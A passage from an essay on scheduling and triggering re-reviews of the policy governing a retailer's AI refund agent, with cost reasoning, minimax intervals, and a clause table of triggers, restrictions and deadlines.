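Clustering doesn't by itself affect the average wait, but it makes the timing of reviews matter. If the holiday changes take effect on 1 November, a missed change waits 151 days when the six-monthly reviews fall on 1 October and 1 April, but 30 days when they fall on 1 December and 1 June. The retailer should therefore schedule a review shortly after its busiest period of change begins.

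More seriously, one event can both invalidate the policy and disable a trigger. When the head of customer service leaves, the retailer loses a safeguard and the person who would have reported its loss. Trigger coverage is then lowest when the retailer needs it most, and an average of 0.75 over two quiet years is not a reliable estimate of coverage at that point. It helps to send each alarm to two people in different departments and to have the personnel department keep track of the review date.

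Clusters of triggers also produce a string of re-reviews. *Sporadic event-based control of first-order linear stochastic systems* points out that any real event-based controller needs a minimum time between events. The retailer can use one re-review for triggers that fire within two weeks of each other, which saves work and lets the reviewer see how the changes combine. It should still apply any temporary restriction on the day each trigger fires.

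### Rare, large harms

The formula uses the average harm, which can hide a rare but very expensive change. Suppose that one invalidating change in 60, or about one every ten years, would cost $2 million per year of stale time, perhaps because it lets fraudsters redirect parcels. The other 59 would each cost about $6,800 per year of stale time. The average is still $40,000, so the formula still gives a review interval of 6.2 months. But if the expensive change happens just after a review and the triggers miss it, it could cost the retailer about $1 million before the next review.

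A retailer that can't afford to lose more than $250,000 should start from that limit instead. At $2 million a year, the loss reaches $250,000 in six and a half weeks, so someone has to check for this failure at least that often. A hard limit is usually cheaper than more reviews. If the customer database accepts no more than five address changes a day from the agent, the loss stays small even if nobody notices.

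Control theory offers a similar reason to be careful with averages. The advantage that Åström and Bernhardsson found for event-triggered control was in the average error. Some engineers instead judge a controller by the worst error that a disturbance of a given size can cause. *Event-triggered control cannot improve the $\ell_2$ gain of $h_\infty$ optimal periodic control* (2023) shows that, on a measure of this kind, event-triggered control can't both improve on the best periodic controller and communicate less often on average.

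### When coverage is unknown

A retailer with a new agent has no record from which to estimate coverage. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax schedule, which makes the worst case as mild as possible, for equipment whose chance of failure is unknown. Using the same idea, a retailer that believes only that coverage is between 0 and 0.75 can review every 4.4 months. The yearly cost of reviews and missed changes will then be at most 6% above the lowest possible for any coverage in that range.

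Overconfidence in the triggers is much more expensive. A retailer that believed its triggers caught 99% of changes would wait 31 months between reviews. If the true figure were 75%, it would pay about $80,600 a year instead of $31,000. It would also be slow to discover the mistake, because only a review can reveal what the triggers missed. The retailer should therefore start with a review every four months and move to every six months once it has evidence that the triggers catch 75% of changes. It should extend the interval beyond six months only after several reviews have searched hard with fresh evidence and found almost nothing.

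The other inputs are uncertain too, but the square root reduces their effect. If h is four times the retailer's estimate, the best interval shrinks only by half.

### A review clause for the refund agent

The clause below uses a backstop date, so the agent gets a full re-review after a serious trigger or after six months, whichever comes first. It assumes the retailer already has two years of records. A retailer with a new agent would replace "six months" with "four months" in rule 4.

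| Trigger | Depth of re-review | Restriction until the decision | Deadline for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $100 on one order, or an error that only luck made harmless | Full | Clerks handle all refunds | Two weeks |
| Four or more wrong approvals in the weekly check of 50 | Targeted, with the launch tests rerun | $50 limit | One week |
| More than 2,500 requests in a week | Targeted: recalculate the expected loss | $75 limit | One week |
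| New model, tool or data source from a supplier | Tests first; targeted if one group of tests is worse, full if several are | Old version stays; $50 limit if it has already gone | Before adoption; two days for tests if the change is already live |
| Proposed change to tasks, users, permissions, limits or human checks | According to its grade | The change waits | Before it goes live |
| New owner, approver, weekly checker or refund-limit engineer | Handover test; full if the owner and the approver both change within six months | $50 limit if the post is empty for a month | One week for the test; two weeks for a full re-review |
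| Third targeted change since the last full re-review, or an expected loss above $5,000 a week | Full | No new powers for the agent | Two weeks; before the change goes live if it is still a proposal |
| Backstop date | Full | $50 limit from the next day | The date itself |

1. **When the deadline starts.** The deadline runs from the moment the signal appears in a log or anyone at the retailer learns of the event, even if the owner hears of it later. The person who notices it tells both the owner and the internal auditor the same day.
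2. **What each depth means.** A targeted re-review covers the affected claims and whatever depends on them, and a full one covers the whole policy. The reviewer lists all changes since the last full re-review before reading the trigger log, tries to get a $130 refund through every payment route, and compares approved refunds with the warehouse's records.
3. **Decision.** The approver decides to keep, change or suspend the policy, and gives reasons. If the deadline passes without a decision, the restriction stays. If there was no restriction, the limit falls to $50.
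4. **Resetting the date.** Only a completed full re-review resets the backstop date, to six months after the decision. A targeted re-review, a handover test or a rerun of the tests leaves the date where it was.
5. **Several triggers at once.** Triggers within two weeks of each other may share one re-review. The earliest deadline and the strictest restriction apply.
6. **Who may tighten.** The owner, the approver or the internal auditor may lower the limit or stop the agent at any time without asking anyone.
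7. **Who may waive.** The approver may postpone a re-review once, by up to 30 days, if the internal auditor agrees in writing. Any restriction stays in force, and the limit is $50 in the meantime. The owner may not waive or postpone anything. Nobody may waive the re-review that follows refunds above $100 on one order, or let a proposed change go live before its review.
8. **Records.** The internal auditor logs every trigger, including false alarms, with the date of the change, the date someone noticed it and the date of the decision. After each full re-review, the auditor uses the log to re-estimate trigger coverage and the average delay, and recommends whether to alter the interval.

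The $50 limit allows more time for the re-review, with moderate inconvenience to customers. At 2,000 requests a week, the agent could wrongly approve 5% of them before the expected loss reached $5,000, compared with 2.5% under the $100 limit. More customers would have to wait for a clerk, which would give the head of customer service a reason to finish the re-review quickly.

The payment system can enforce the backstop date. At each full re-review, the engineer sets the $100 limit to expire on the next backstop date. On that date, the limit falls to $50 unless the approver has signed a new decision.
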